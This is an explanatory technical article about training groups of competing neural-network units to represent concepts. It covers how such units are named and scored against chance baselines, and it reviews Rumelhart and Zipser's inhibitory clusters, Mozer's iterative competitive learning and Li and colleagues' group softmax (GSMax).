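# Learning concept-like units without labels through competition within groups of neurons

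## Groups of competing units and how they are scored

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", through a series of stages called layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and often replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Training consists of running many examples through the network and adjusting the weights slightly each time to move the final output towards the correct one.

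In supervised training, the labels directly specify only what the last layer should output. A network that sorts photographs into dogs and cats has a "dog" unit in its last layer because a programmer put it there. Nobody specifies what the units in the middle layers should respond to, and training adjusts their weights only to improve performance on the final task. Competition within groups is meant to influence these layers without additional labels. The designer divides the units of a layer into fixed groups and makes it hard for two units in the same group to be active for the same input. The aim is for a group to represent a concept, such as dogs, and for its units to represent the breeds, even though the training data contain no breed labels.

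### Units and concepts

A network would be much easier to inspect if each unit stood for exactly one concept. Anyone could look for poodles in the network's internal state by reading one number, and could measure the poodle unit's effect on the output by setting it to zero. Units in ordinary networks mostly don't work this way. *NeurFlow* (2025), which presents a method for sorting neurons into groups after training, notes that one unit can encode several distinct visual features while several other units all capture the same feature. Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated concepts polysemantic. A common explanation, summarised in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), is superposition: a network represents more features than a layer has units, so each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many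 units, rather than to its own unit.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tested whether single units match human concepts better than other directions in activation space do. They collected images with labelled regions for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with the labelled regions. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the total area covered by the two. They then applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, which replaced each unit with a mixture of the original units. The next layer can undo a rotation, so no information was lost, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. When they retrained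 the upper layers of a similar network, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotated activations and 51.9% without the rotation.

Units in trained networks already match nameable concepts more often than arbitrary directions do, even without specifically training them to do so. It is therefore at least plausible that a suitable constraint could make them match better. But the test's four per cent threshold is low, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a unit matching a concept missing from their list would score poorly.

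### One winner per group

The argument for groups starts from the observation that many variations of a concept exclude each other. An edge at a given spot in an image can't be both vertical and horizontal, and a purebred dog can't be both a beagle and a poodle. Li, Jia and Wang (2016) based a design on this in *Automatic Discoveries of Physical and Semantic Concepts*. Their group for edges would have one unit per orientation, with at most one active for any patch of the image. A unit in the next layer that takes the maximum over the group would then respond to an edge of any orientation. The group as a whole represents "edge", and its active unit indicates the orientation. Groups can also be stacked, because a variation is usually a concept with variations of its own. Fish, for example, are one kind of aquatic animal, and there are many kinds of fish.

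A competition prior is any rule or penalty that makes it hard for two units in the same group to be active together. It constrains the form of what a group learns, but doesn't ensure that the units represent concepts. Mutually exclusive categories such as beagles and poodles fit a group with one winner, but so do many alternatives that nobody would call concepts, such as dark and bright pictures. Some real variations are also not mutually exclusive, since one photograph can show two dogs. Li and colleagues mention the similar case of two views of a face at different places in one image, but set it aside as a matter of location.

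If all twelve units in a layer compete and one wins, the layer can be in only twelve states, and the winning unit has to represent the entire input. If the same units form four groups of three, with one winner in each, the layer can be in 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 states, and each winner needs to represent only one aspect of the input. *Competitive learning to generate sparse representations for associative memory* (2023) begins with a single winner-take-all group that encodes a whole input, then replaces it with many groups, each of which receives its own randomly placed patch of the visual field. Each group therefore corresponds to a place in the image. Making groups correspond to concepts is more ambitious, because every group may receive the same input, and something other than wiring then has to make the groups differ.

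Competition can also occur between groups, which is easy to confuse with competition within a group because the vocabulary is nearly the same. In *Learning Winner-take-all Competition Between Groups of Neurons in Lateral Inhibitory Networks*, Xie, Hahnloser and Seung (2000) arranged the inhibition in a network so that only the members of one group can stay active together. The members of the winning group fire jointly, and their joint pattern represents the object. This is nearly the reverse of competition within a group, where members suppress one another so that a single unit can carry the meaning.

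### Hard and soft competition

Suppose a group has three units and their activations for some photograph are 2, 1 and −1. Hard competition, or winner-take-all, passes on the largest and sets the others to zero:

$$(2,\ 1,\ -1)\ \longrightarrow\ (2,\ 0,\ 0).$$

The output records which unit won and how strongly. Maxout, a related function that *How important are activation functions in regression and classification?* (2022) describes, would output only the number 2. That loses the identity of the winner, which anyone hoping to read variations off a group needs.

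In training with hard competition, the losing units output zero and would still do so if their weights were slightly different, so the usual training signal doesn't change them. A unit that starts out badly placed may therefore never win and never improve. Such a unit is called dead because it takes up a place in the group but represents nothing. Winner-take-all does not itself make the units win equally often, but designers have several ways to address this problem.

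Soft competition avoids the all-or-nothing step. The usual tool is the softmax, which raises the number $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each activation and divides each result by the sum of all of them. With a temperature $T$, which divides the activations beforehand, the output of unit $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/T}}.$$

For activations 2, 1 and −1 at $T = 1$, the powers of $e$ are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37. Their sum is 10.48, so the outputs are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, which add up to 1 before rounding. The second unit produces about a quarter of the total output, and training can still adjust it.

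Halving the temperature doubles every activation before the exponentials, giving 4, 2 and −2. The outputs become about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002.

| Temperature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | below 0.0001 |

Each halving of the temperature $T$ squares the ratio between any two outputs in a group. The winner's output is 2.7 times the runner-up's at $T = 1$, 7.4 times at $T = 0.5$ and 55 times at $T = 0.25$. As $T$ approaches 0, the winner's output approaches 1 and the others approach 0. Doubling all the weights into a group has the same effect as halving its temperature. Training can therefore sharpen or weaken the competition without changing $T$, and readers can tell little from a reported temperature unless they also know how large the activations are.

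The softmax also ignores the overall level of activation. It gives the same output for (2, 1, −1) as for (12, 11, 9), because it depends only on the differences between the inputs. Since the outputs always add up to 1, a group for dog breeds must divide that total among the breeds even when the photograph shows a lorry. Some designs therefore add a rest state, an extra option that means no unit is active.

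### Naming the units

After training, the units in a group are identified only by number. To find out whether they correspond to breeds, a researcher runs photographs of known breeds through the network and counts how often each unit in the group wins for each breed. Here is an invented result for 300 photographs, 100 of each breed.

| | Beagle | Poodle | Terrier | Total won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
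| Unit 1 | 50 | 5 | 10 | 65 |
| Unit 2 | 45 | 10 | 15 | 70 |
| Unit 3 | 5 | 85 | 75 | 165 |

Majority-vote matching names each unit after the most frequent category among the inputs it wins. Units 1 and 2 both become beagle units, and unit 3 becomes a poodle unit. The score is the share of photographs whose winning unit has the right name, which is (50 + 45 + 85) / 300, or 60%. Researchers who study clustering (sorting data into groups without labels) call this measure purity, or many-to-one accuracy.

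One-to-one matching uses each category once and looks for the assignment with the highest total agreement. With three units there are six possible assignments. The best one matches unit 1 to beagles, unit 2 to terriers and unit 3 to poodles, which gives a score of (50 + 15 + 85) / 300, or 50%. With twenty units there are more than two quintillion assignments, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in time that grows only with the cube of the number of units (Gagolewski, 2024, *Normalised Clustering Accuracy*). The method can also be used to compare two networks. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) uses it to pair up the features of two separately trained models.

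Some authors match greedily as a shortcut. They fix the best single pair, then the best pair among what remains, and so on. This can miss a matching with a much higher total. Suppose unit 1 wins 10 beagles and 9 poodles, while unit 2 wins 9 beagles and no poodles. Greedy matching assigns "beagle" to unit 1 and "poodle" to unit 2, for a total of 10. Swapping the two labels gives 18.

In the table with three breeds, majority voting scores 60% even though it names no unit terrier. Unit 3 wins 75 of the 100 terriers, but it also wins 85 poodles and hardly separates the two breeds. The one-to-one score is appropriately lower, but one-to-one matching names unit 2 terrier based on only 15 terriers out of 70 photographs. Both rules can mislead anyone who reads only the names. Their scores can also differ greatly. *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (Fränti, 2026) gives a small example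 in which the same two clusterings agree at 75% when several clusters may share a match and at 50% when they may not.

The number of units affects the two rules differently. *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS induction* (Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman, 2010) scored programs that sort words into grammatical classes without labels against 45 hand-assigned tags. As the number of clusters in one program increased to 200, its majority-vote score rose to almost 85%. Its one-to-one score peaked at around 25 to 30 clusters and then mostly fell, since each cluster beyond the number of tags is left unnamed and adds nothing to the score. A group with more units than known variations will therefore score well by majority vote but poorly by one-to-one matching, and neither score measures whether the extra units picked up something real, like the difference between puppies and adult dogs.

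Both rules also depend on a supplied list of categories. An image-text model can suggest the names, which removes the need for hand-labelled breeds, but the quality of the names then depends on that model.

### The floor under a majority vote

With majority voting, a score well above zero can mean nothing at all. Take $N$ inputs in $K$ equally frequent categories and any number of units. Let $c_{u,k}$ be the number of inputs of category $k$ that unit $u$ wins, and $w_u$ the total number of inputs that it wins. The largest of $K$ numbers is never smaller than their average, so for every unit

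$$\max_k c_{u,k} \ \ge\ \frac{w_u}{K}.$$

Each input has exactly one winner, so the $w_u$ add up to $N$. Adding the inequality over all units and dividing by $N$ gives

$$\text{majority-vote score}\ =\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_u \max_k c_{u,k}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_u \frac{w_u}{K}\ =\ \frac{1}{K}.$$

With five breeds, every network scores at least 20% on the inputs used to name its units. Dead units do not change this, since they add zero to both sides. If the categories are unequal in size, the minimum is higher, because naming every unit after the most common category would already score that category's share of the inputs, and a majority vote does at least as well.

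Purity can be close to 0 only when there are very many categories. Stanford NLP's textbook section *Evaluation of clustering* doesn't make this plain: it gives the lower bound as 0.0 and says bad clusterings have purity close to 0. In its worked example, a clustering of 17 documents in three classes has a purity of 0.71, and no clustering of those documents could have a purity below a third.

One-to-one matching has the same floor when there are as many units as categories. The average agreement over all possible assignments of names is exactly $N/K$, and the best assignment must do at least as well as the average. Gagolewski objects that this floor changes with the number of clusters, and proposes subtracting it and rescaling so that an even spread scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. For the invented breeds, the 50% becomes (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.25.

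Random assignment scores above the 20% floor. With five units, 500 inputs in five categories of 100, and a winner drawn at random for each input, a given unit wins about 20 inputs from each category, with a standard deviation of 4. The majority vote credits each unit with the largest of its five counts, which is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or 24.7. Across five units, that makes roughly 123 inputs out of 500, or about 25%. Someone who took 20% as the chance level would therefore mistake the result of random assignment for a five-point gain.

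This bonus depends on the number of inputs and units. With 50,000 inputs instead of 500, it shrinks to half a point. With 50 units sharing the same 500 inputs, random assignment scores about 37%. With one unit per input, purity is always 100%, as *A Survey and Implementation of Performance Metrics for Self-Organized Maps* (2020) warns.

Christodoulopoulos and colleagues published these reference values for their word classes, and the values are as expected from the arithmetic. Under majority vote, sorting the words at random into 45 clusters scored 13.97%, as did putting every word into one cluster, because in both cases every cluster is labeled with the most common tag. The naive estimate of 1/45, or 2.2%, is far below that score but close to the 2.42% that the random clusters scored under one-to-one matching.

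### Three comparisons

A score for a group of competing units needs to be compared with a shuffled baseline, a control network, and a score that uses unit names chosen on different data. These comparisons catch different mistakes, and passing one is no evidence that the score would pass another.

The shuffled baseline takes the least computation. The researcher keeps the list of winners, shuffles the category labels among the inputs, renames the units and recomputes the score, several hundred times. Each unit keeps its number of wins, including the dead units with none, so the average shuffled score is what the naming rule would produce if winners and categories were unrelated. If a group only handles dogs, the researcher should shuffle labels only among the dogs. Otherwise the real score will beat the baseline partly because the network can tell dogs from lorries, which it already learned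 from the broad labels.

Researchers who study language models with probes use a similar method. A probe is a small classifier that reads some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Because a flexible enough probe can learn almost anything, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also trained probes on randomly assigned labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents selectivity as the baseline for probe performance. Probes on one layer of the language model ELMo had about the same part-of-speech accuracy as probes on a random representation, but their selectivity differed.

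There is less agreement on how to build the random task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controlled baselines but objects that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks give each word one fixed random label, so "love" would always be a noun or always a verb. A model that only memorises labels then does best, and the task hardly resembles language.

A shuffle can show that the winners are related to the categories, but not that competition caused the relation. Beagles look alike, and even a network with random weights will tend to treat similar pictures similarly. To test the effect of competition, the researcher compares the network with a control that has the same architecture and training but no competition. In the control, the researcher counts the unit with the largest activation in each group as the winner, though nothing suppressed the others.

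Work on sparse autoencoders shows why scores need to be compared with controls. A sparse autoencoder is a model trained to rebuild a network's activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues trained versions in which some components stayed at or near their random starting values. These partly random versions scored 0.87 on a standard measure of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at picking out known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted edits to the network's behaviour. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with randomised weights and found that several common measures did not clearly separate these models from trained ones. These results do not prove that the trained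 features are meaningless, but a score of 0.90 is weak evidence of successful training when a partly random version scores 0.87.

The remaining comparison, and the simplest, is to name the units using one half of the labelled inputs and compute the score on the other half. A unit named "beagle" only because it happened to receive extra beagles in the first half is unlikely to receive extra beagles again in the second, so the score for random assignment to five equal categories falls from about 25% to the chance level of 20% on average. When Christodoulopoulos and colleagues gave every word of their corpus its own cluster, the majority-vote score was 100%, but the score with names taken from the other half was 0%, because none of the clusters in the second half had a name. For up to 200 clusters, however, the two scores were so close that one curve hid the other on their plot. The names were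 based on a whole newspaper corpus, so luck had little effect on them, and having many clusters was still an advantage. Using separate data for naming matters most when there are few labelled inputs per unit, and it does not make the score of a group of fifty units comparable with that of a group of five.

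## Inhibitory clusters in the 1980s

In 1985 David Rumelhart and David Zipser published a paper on experiments with groups of competing units, which they called inhibitory clusters. Rumelhart and McClelland reprinted it in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), a two-volume book on neural networks. Each layer above the input was divided into clusters, and each unit belonged to only one. All the units in a cluster received the same input lines, each either on or off. The competition was winner-take-all, with the winner's output fixed at 1. The network had no labels and no task. It adjusted its weights by a fixed rule after each input, and the experimenters then looked at which inputs each unit won.

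### The learning rule

A unit's weights are all positive and add up to 1. When a unit loses, its weights stay as they are. When it wins, every weight gives up the same proportion $g$ of its value, and the lines that are on share the proceeds equally. If $n$ lines are on, and $c_i$ is 1 for a line that is on and 0 for a line that is off, the winner's weight on line $i$ changes by

$$\Delta w_i = g\left(\frac{c_i}{n} - w_i\right).$$

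Suppose a group has two units and four input lines. Unit A has weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), unit B has (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), and an input turns on lines 1 and 3. Unit A receives 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and unit B receives 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so A wins. With $g = 0.1$, A's weights shrink to (0.36, 0.27, 0.18, 0.09), which frees 0.1. The weights on lines 1 and 3 each gain 0.05, giving (0.41, 0.27, 0.23, 0.09), which still add up to 1. If the same input appears again, A will receive 0.64 and B will still receive 0.4.

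The fixed total weight on each unit's input lines is meant to keep one class from absorbing every input. Frank Rosenblatt met this problem in the 1950s, when he tried to make a network sort its inputs into two classes unaided. His first version let weights grow without limit. Whichever class started with more inputs gained weight faster, and inputs moved to it from the other class until it held all of them. A unit with a fixed total can strengthen some lines only by weakening others.

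Once the weights have stopped drifting, the gains and losses on each line must cancel out, on average, over the inputs that the unit wins. If every input turns on $n$ lines, this gives

$$w_i = \frac{1}{n}\,P(\text{line } i \text{ is on} \mid \text{the unit wins}).$$

The unit's response to an input is the sum of these weights over the lines that the input turns on. This sum equals the fraction of the input's active lines that it shares, on average, with the inputs the unit already wins. Under this rule, inputs are therefore similar only to the extent that they share active lines.

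### Neighbouring points on a grid

The simplest experiments used 16 input lines, which Rumelhart and Zipser drew as a 4 × 4 grid. Each input turned on two adjacent points, so there were 24 possible inputs. A single group of two units at first divided the inputs chaotically. After 400 presentations, each unit responded to one half of the grid, usually with a horizontal or vertical border between the halves and rarely with a diagonal one.

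The network received 16 unordered lines, and the grid exists only in the drawing. Two lines were neighbours only in that they sometimes came on together. The group recovered a spatial layout from those coincidences alone, which is a real success for a rule this simple.

An analysis in the chapter explains the shape of the halves. For inputs of this kind, the most stable division is the one that minimises

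$$\sum_i \frac{B_i}{N_i},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of inputs that unit $i$ wins and $B_i$ counts the cases in which one of those inputs overlaps an input that another unit wins. Short borders make the sum smaller, and so do equal shares. With 24 inputs and two units, a division into 6 and 18 beats a division into 12 and 12 only if its border is less than three quarters as long. This is a preference for equally common variations, and it applies whether or not the world contains any.

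The network also doesn't always reach the best division. In a network with four units, three covered compact squares after 4,000 presentations, but the fourth covered two unconnected patches, making it polysemantic on a very small scale.

The way units divide up the inputs may also change during training. Grossberg (1987), in *Competitive Learning*, replied that all the models in the 1985 paper learn in a way that is unstable over time and need additional mechanisms to stabilise them. Rumelhart and Zipser had already granted part of this, writing that inputs which don't fall into neat clusters can keep changing the weights, so that different units win the same input at different times. This is a serious defect if the goal is to name units, since a name that is right at one point may be wrong after further training.

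### Units that never win

The next experiments used letters drawn in dots on a 7 × 14 grid, with room for two letters side by side. Much of the grid stayed blank whichever letters appeared, so a unit whose initial weights lay mostly on those blank points could be dead from the start.

Rumelhart and Zipser tried two fixes for dead units. In the first, leaky learning, losing units follow the same rule as the winner, but at about a tenth of its rate. In the worked example above, a rate of 0.01 would move unit B's weights from (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) to (0.104, 0.198, 0.302, 0.396) and raise its response to that input from 0.400 to 0.406. A dead unit's weights slowly move towards the inputs until it starts to win some of them and learns from those at the full rate.

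The second solution gives each unit a threshold that falls whenever the unit loses and rises whenever it wins. A unit that keeps losing becomes increasingly sensitive and must eventually win. The two methods produced similar results in the experiments. With leaky learning, the mathematical analysis above still holds as long as the losers' learning rate is small enough, whereas the moving threshold is harder to analyse and may distort the competition.

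### Letters or whole strings

When a group of two units learned from the strings AA, AB, BA and BB, each unit came to stand for a letter in one position. In some runs, one unit won AA and AB and the other won BA and BB, so the winning unit indicated the first letter. In other runs, it indicated the second. With four units, each unit won exactly one string.

The two-unit result is weaker than Rumelhart and Zipser suggest in calling it unequivocal. There are only three ways to divide four strings into two pairs, and two of them separate the strings by the letter in one position. A group that picked an even division at random would look like a letter detector two times out of three.

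A second experiment used the strings AA, AB, AC, AD, BA, BB, BC and BD, so the first position had two possible letters and the second had four. A group of two units always divided the strings by the first letter, and a group of four always divided them by the second. These results are much harder to put down to luck, because eight strings can be split into two equal halves in 35 ways and into four pairs in 105 ways, and each group found the same division every time.

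| Strings | Units in the group | What each unit came to stand for |
|---|---|---|
| AA, AB, BA, BB | 2 | a letter in one position, which varied by run |
| AA, AB, BA, BB | 4 | one whole string |
| A or B, then A, B, C or D | 2 | a letter in the first position |
| A or B, then A, B, C or D | 4 | a letter in the second position |

The inputs contained two levels of structure, and the designer's choice of group size determined which one the units represented. This is convenient if the designer knows how many variations a concept has. Otherwise the designer has to guess, and a wrong guess produces no obvious sign of error.

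In another run the inputs were the single letters A, B, E and S. A group of two units put A with E and B with S, because those pairs share the most points in the dot font. Rumelhart and Zipser then added a second letter that paired the first letters differently, using the strings AA, BA, SB and EB. One unit now won for AA and BA, and the other for SB and EB. When they removed the second letter, the units still grouped A with B and S with E. The second letter had acted as a teaching signal, although the learning rule treated it like any other part of the input.

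### Horizontal and vertical lines

In their most instructive experiment, Rumelhart and Zipser tried unsuccessfully to get a network to separate horizontal lines from vertical ones. Each input was a single row or column of a 6 × 6 grid.

A single group of two units can't have one unit win on every column and the other on every row, whatever the weights. Each pixel lies on exactly one row and one column, so a unit's responses to the six columns add up to its total weight, which is 1, and so do its responses to the six rows. If one unit responded more strongly than the other to every column, its column responses would add up to more than the other's, but both sums are 1.

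Rumelhart and Zipser knew this and hoped for a more modest result. One group might divide the columns between its two units and be insensitive to rows, while another group did the reverse. A further layer could then use the output of both groups to tell rows from columns. Typically, though, each unit in a group won three rows and three columns, so the winning unit did not indicate whether the input was a row or a column.

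This happens because two different rows have no pixels in common, while a row and a column always share one. The rule measures similarity only by shared pixels, so it treats a horizontal line as more like every vertical line than like any other horizontal line. The formula for the settled weights implies that if one unit won all the rows and the other all the columns, both would have the same weight on every pixel and respond to every line with exactly 1/6, so every competition would be a tie. If each unit instead wins three rows and three columns, it responds three times as strongly to its own lines (1/4) as to the other unit's lines (1/12). The hoped-for arrangement is also unstable, since the units in a group that was indifferent to rows would tie on each one, and a few chance wins on some row would give one unit the extra weight to keep winning that row.

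To a person, horizontal lines have their direction in common. The inputs don't represent direction, so competition cannot recover it.

To fix this, Rumelhart and Zipser added another teaching input. They doubled the width of the grid and used the left half for teaching. Whenever the right half showed any row, the left half showed its top row, and whenever the right half showed any column, the left half showed its leftmost column. A group of two units now separated rows from columns, but it relied only on the left half. Each unit's weights in the right half were uniform, and when the teaching input was removed, the units responded at random.

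In a group of four units, two divided the columns between them, three each, and the other two divided the rows. This time the sorting persisted without the teaching input, because a unit that wins only three columns has all its right-hand weight on those three and responds to them twice as strongly as either of the row units does.

The final network had two layers. In the first, two groups of four units received the grid. In the second, one group of two units received the outputs of those eight. One of the two units came to respond to every vertical line and the other to every horizontal line, and they again continued to do so after the teaching input was removed.

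The network learned from labels, because the left half of the grid gave the answer, horizontal or vertical, in every training example. The network found for itself only how to split the six columns into two sets of three. That split is arbitrary, since parallel lines never overlap and all ten possible splits are therefore equally good.

The stacked network also depended on its two lower groups happening to split the columns differently. The top layer groups its inputs by overlap as well, so it puts two columns together only if they activate some of the same units below or are linked by a chain of columns that each share units with the next. The different splits created those chains. If the splits had been identical, one set of three columns would have activated two units and the other set two entirely different ones, with no overlap to link the sets. Rumelhart and Zipser mention in a footnote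 that different groups are not certain to find different features. They suggest that groups could be made to "repel" one another, but don't develop the idea.

### Groups that find the same division

Mozer (1990) argues in *Discovering Discrete Distributed Representations with Iterative Competitive Learning* that independent groups given the same input often all find the same division if it is clearly better than the others. In the example of the eight strings, a group of two units always divided the strings by their first letter, so ten such groups would presumably all have done the same, and none would have represented the second letter.

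In his version of the competition, which differs slightly from Rumelhart and Zipser's, the winner is the unit whose weights are closest to the input. Training moves those weights towards the input, so they end up near the average of all the inputs the unit wins. After the first group competes, the network subtracts the winner's weights from the input and passes only the remainder to the second group, which therefore can't encode the same thing again. Further groups continue in the same way. The sum of all the winners' weights approximates the original input.

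Mozer's example has four inputs at the corners of a rectangle twice as wide as it is high. The first group learns the weights (−1, 0) for the left side and (1, 0) for the right. Subtracting the winning unit's weights from each input makes the two sides coincide, so the second group can only separate bottom from top.

| Input | Winner in group 1 | Remainder | Winner in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −0.5) | left | (0, −0.5) | bottom |
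| (−1, 0.5) | left | (0, 0.5) | top |
| (1, −0.5) | right | (0, −0.5) | bottom |
| (1, 0.5) | right | (0, 0.5) | top |

Each corner now has its own pair of winners. Without the subtraction, both groups would tend to learn left against right, because that division leaves a squared error of 0.25 for each corner, compared with 1 for bottom against top. The four corners would then share two codes. Two independent groups could still distinguish all four corners by chance, if an unlucky start left one of them with the worse division, whereas subtraction makes the groups differ systematically.

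Mozer tested the method on image compression. He trained 80 successive groups of two units on 8 × 8 patches from one greyscale photograph, for 125,000 trials. To prevent dead units, he added a penalty that pushed the two units in each group to win equally often, and reduced it to zero as training went on. He considered this more principled than leaky learning. Each group contributes one bit, so all 80 describe a patch of 64 pixels at 1.25 bits per pixel, compared with 8 in the original. Using only the first 64 or 48 groups gives stronger compression without retraining.

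He compared the rebuilt image with results Cottrell, Munro and Zipser had obtained on the same photograph, using a network that compresses each patch through a narrow middle layer. The measure is the logarithm of the signal-to-error ratio, so higher is better.

| Bits per pixel | Cottrell and colleagues' network | Mozer's groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2.324 | 2.366 |
| 1 | 2.170 | 2.270 |
| 0.75 | 1.746 | 2.146 |

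The advantage grows as the code gets shorter. Mozer attributes this to the other network's middle layer producing continuous numbers, which have to be rounded after training, while his groups learn with all-or-nothing outputs from the start. He also admits, "much to my dismay", that his method is virtually identical to multistep vector quantization, an existing data compression technique.

These figures measure how well the groups rebuild the single photograph that supplied the training patches. They don't include a run with independent groups, so they don't measure how much duplication the subtraction prevented. Mozer also didn't compare the units with any list of concepts, and there is some reason to doubt that they would have matched one. After the first subtraction the average remainder is zero, so the two units of each later group must have opposite weights, as (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5)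 do in the rectangle. Such a group represents the two directions of a single contrast, such as a patch that is lighter on the left or lighter on the right.

Subtraction also assumes that the remainder varies in the same way whichever unit won in the first group. This is true of the rectangle. But if the first group separated dogs from lorries, a single second group would have to handle the remainders of both, and the differences between breeds of dog have little in common with the differences between makes of lorry. Mozer saw a geometric version of this problem, in which the remainder varies in one direction on the left and in another on the right. He proposed letting each winner rotate and stretch the remainder as well as shift it, so that the two remainders would line up before the next group competed, but he had not yet tried this.

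## A group softmax trained on broad class labels only

Mozer's groups learned without labels, so nothing tied a group to dogs rather than lorries. Li and colleagues assigned each group a labelled class and left only the division within the class to competition. They observed that labels tie units in the last layer to concepts one example at a time, since every photograph marked "cat" adjusts the cat unit. They hypothesised that a general rule about how units relate to one another could tie units in earlier layers to concepts without further labels. To test this, they trained networks on broad classes such as "aquatic mammals" and checked whether separate units for beavers and whales had appeared.

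### Concepts as transformed prototypes

Li and colleagues define a concept as a prototype together with all its transformed versions. In their formal version, the transformations make up a symmetry group, which has nothing to do with a group of units. It is a set of transformations in which any two performed in succession amount to a third, each one can be undone, and doing nothing is also a member. If $t$ is the prototype and $G$ the symmetry group, the concept is the set

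$$\{\,g t : g \in G\,\},$$

which mathematicians call the orbit of $t$.

Their example of a symmetry group combines quarter turns with shifts. A clockwise quarter turn changes an edge that is dark on the left and light on the right into one that is dark above and light below, and two more turns produce the remaining versions. Ignoring the shifts, the orbit has four members, so a group of neurons for edges would need one unit for each.

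The definition is exact for rotations and shifts, but not for much else. Li and colleagues give the example of a face turning away from the camera. A photograph of one side doesn't show the other, so no fixed formula can produce the new view, and a network would have to learn what is missing. They concede that their definition is limited and that describing such changes may require new mathematics.

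The problem is worse for beavers and whales, because no natural operation on pixels turns one into the other. For their main experiment, Li and colleagues treat super-class membership as the property that the transformations preserve. But any reshuffling of the pictures in a super-class preserves membership, so any collection of those pictures, even a random one, would count as an orbit. The definition can't predict which sub-classes a network will find, so the evidence has to come from the experiments.

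### From a Boltzmann machine to GSMax

Their competition prior is an activation function called GSMax, short for group softmax. They derive it from a Boltzmann machine, a model that assigns a probability to every pattern of units being on or off. With visible units $v$ for the input and hidden units $h$, the probability is

$$p(h, v) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(b^\top h + c^\top v + v^\top W^v h + h^\top W^h h\right),$$

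where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The vectors $b$ and $c$ make individual units more or less likely to be on, $W^v$ connects the input to the hidden units, and $W^h$ connects the hidden units to each other. A positive connection makes it more likely that two units will be on together, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Li and colleagues fix $W^h$ instead of learning it. They set the connection between two different units in the same group to $-\infty$ and the connection between units in different groups to 0. Any pattern with two active units in one group then has a factor of $e^{-\infty} = 0$ and can't occur. The zeros between groups make the groups independent given the input, so each can be computed separately.

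A group of three units has eight on-off patterns, of which four survive: unit 1 alone, unit 2 alone, unit 3 alone, and none. Write $a_i$ for the usual activation of unit $i$, its weighted sum of inputs plus its constant $b_i$. The pattern in which only unit $i$ is on has weight $e^{a_i}$. The pattern with no active unit has weight $e^0 = 1$. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probability that unit $i$ is on:

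$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{1 + \sum_k e^{a_k}}.$$

This is the softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator, which represents the rest state. The network uses $p_i$ as the output of unit $i$ instead of drawing a winner at random, so it can train by ordinary gradient descent. A temperature $T$ divides every $a_i$ but leaves the 1 unchanged.

For the earlier example of activations 2, 1 and −1, the extra 1 raises the denominator from 10.48 to 11.48. The outputs fall from 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 to about 0.64, 0.24 and 0.03, which leaves 0.09 for the rest state. Unlike an ordinary softmax, GSMax also responds to the overall level of activation:

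| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Rest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 11, 9 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | below 0.00001 |
| 2, 1, −1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| −3, −4, −6 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.93 |

A group for dog breeds can therefore stay nearly inactive when the photograph shows a lorry. The rest state acts like an extra unit whose activation is always 0. As the temperature approaches 0, the unit with the largest activation wins if that activation is positive, and otherwise no unit wins. In a group of one unit, GSMax is the logistic function $e^a/(1+e^a)$, a standard activation function with no competition between units.

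A similar construction appeared in 2009, when *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* introduced probabilistic max-pooling. It also allows at most one active unit in a block and includes a state in which none is active. The units in such a block detect the same feature at neighbouring places, so the winner indicates where the feature is. GSMax instead uses the winner to identify which of several features is present at a single place. Li and colleagues cite neither that paper nor Rumelhart and Zipser's.

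### Pairs of filters

Li and colleagues first looked at edges. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and applied GSMax at a temperature of 0.5 after each of its three convolutional layers and its one large fully connected layer. A convolutional layer applies each of its filters, which are sets of weights, at every position in the image. The group sizes were 2, 11, 8 and 50, so the 192 filters in the first layer formed 96 pairs.

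Li and colleagues inspected plots of some of these pairs. A vertical edge filter tended to share its group with a horizontal one, and a diagonal filter with the opposite diagonal. As they acknowledge, ordinary networks also learn edges in many orientations, but nobody can tell in advance which filters will be related. With the group softmax, the related filters ended up in the groups the designers had laid out.

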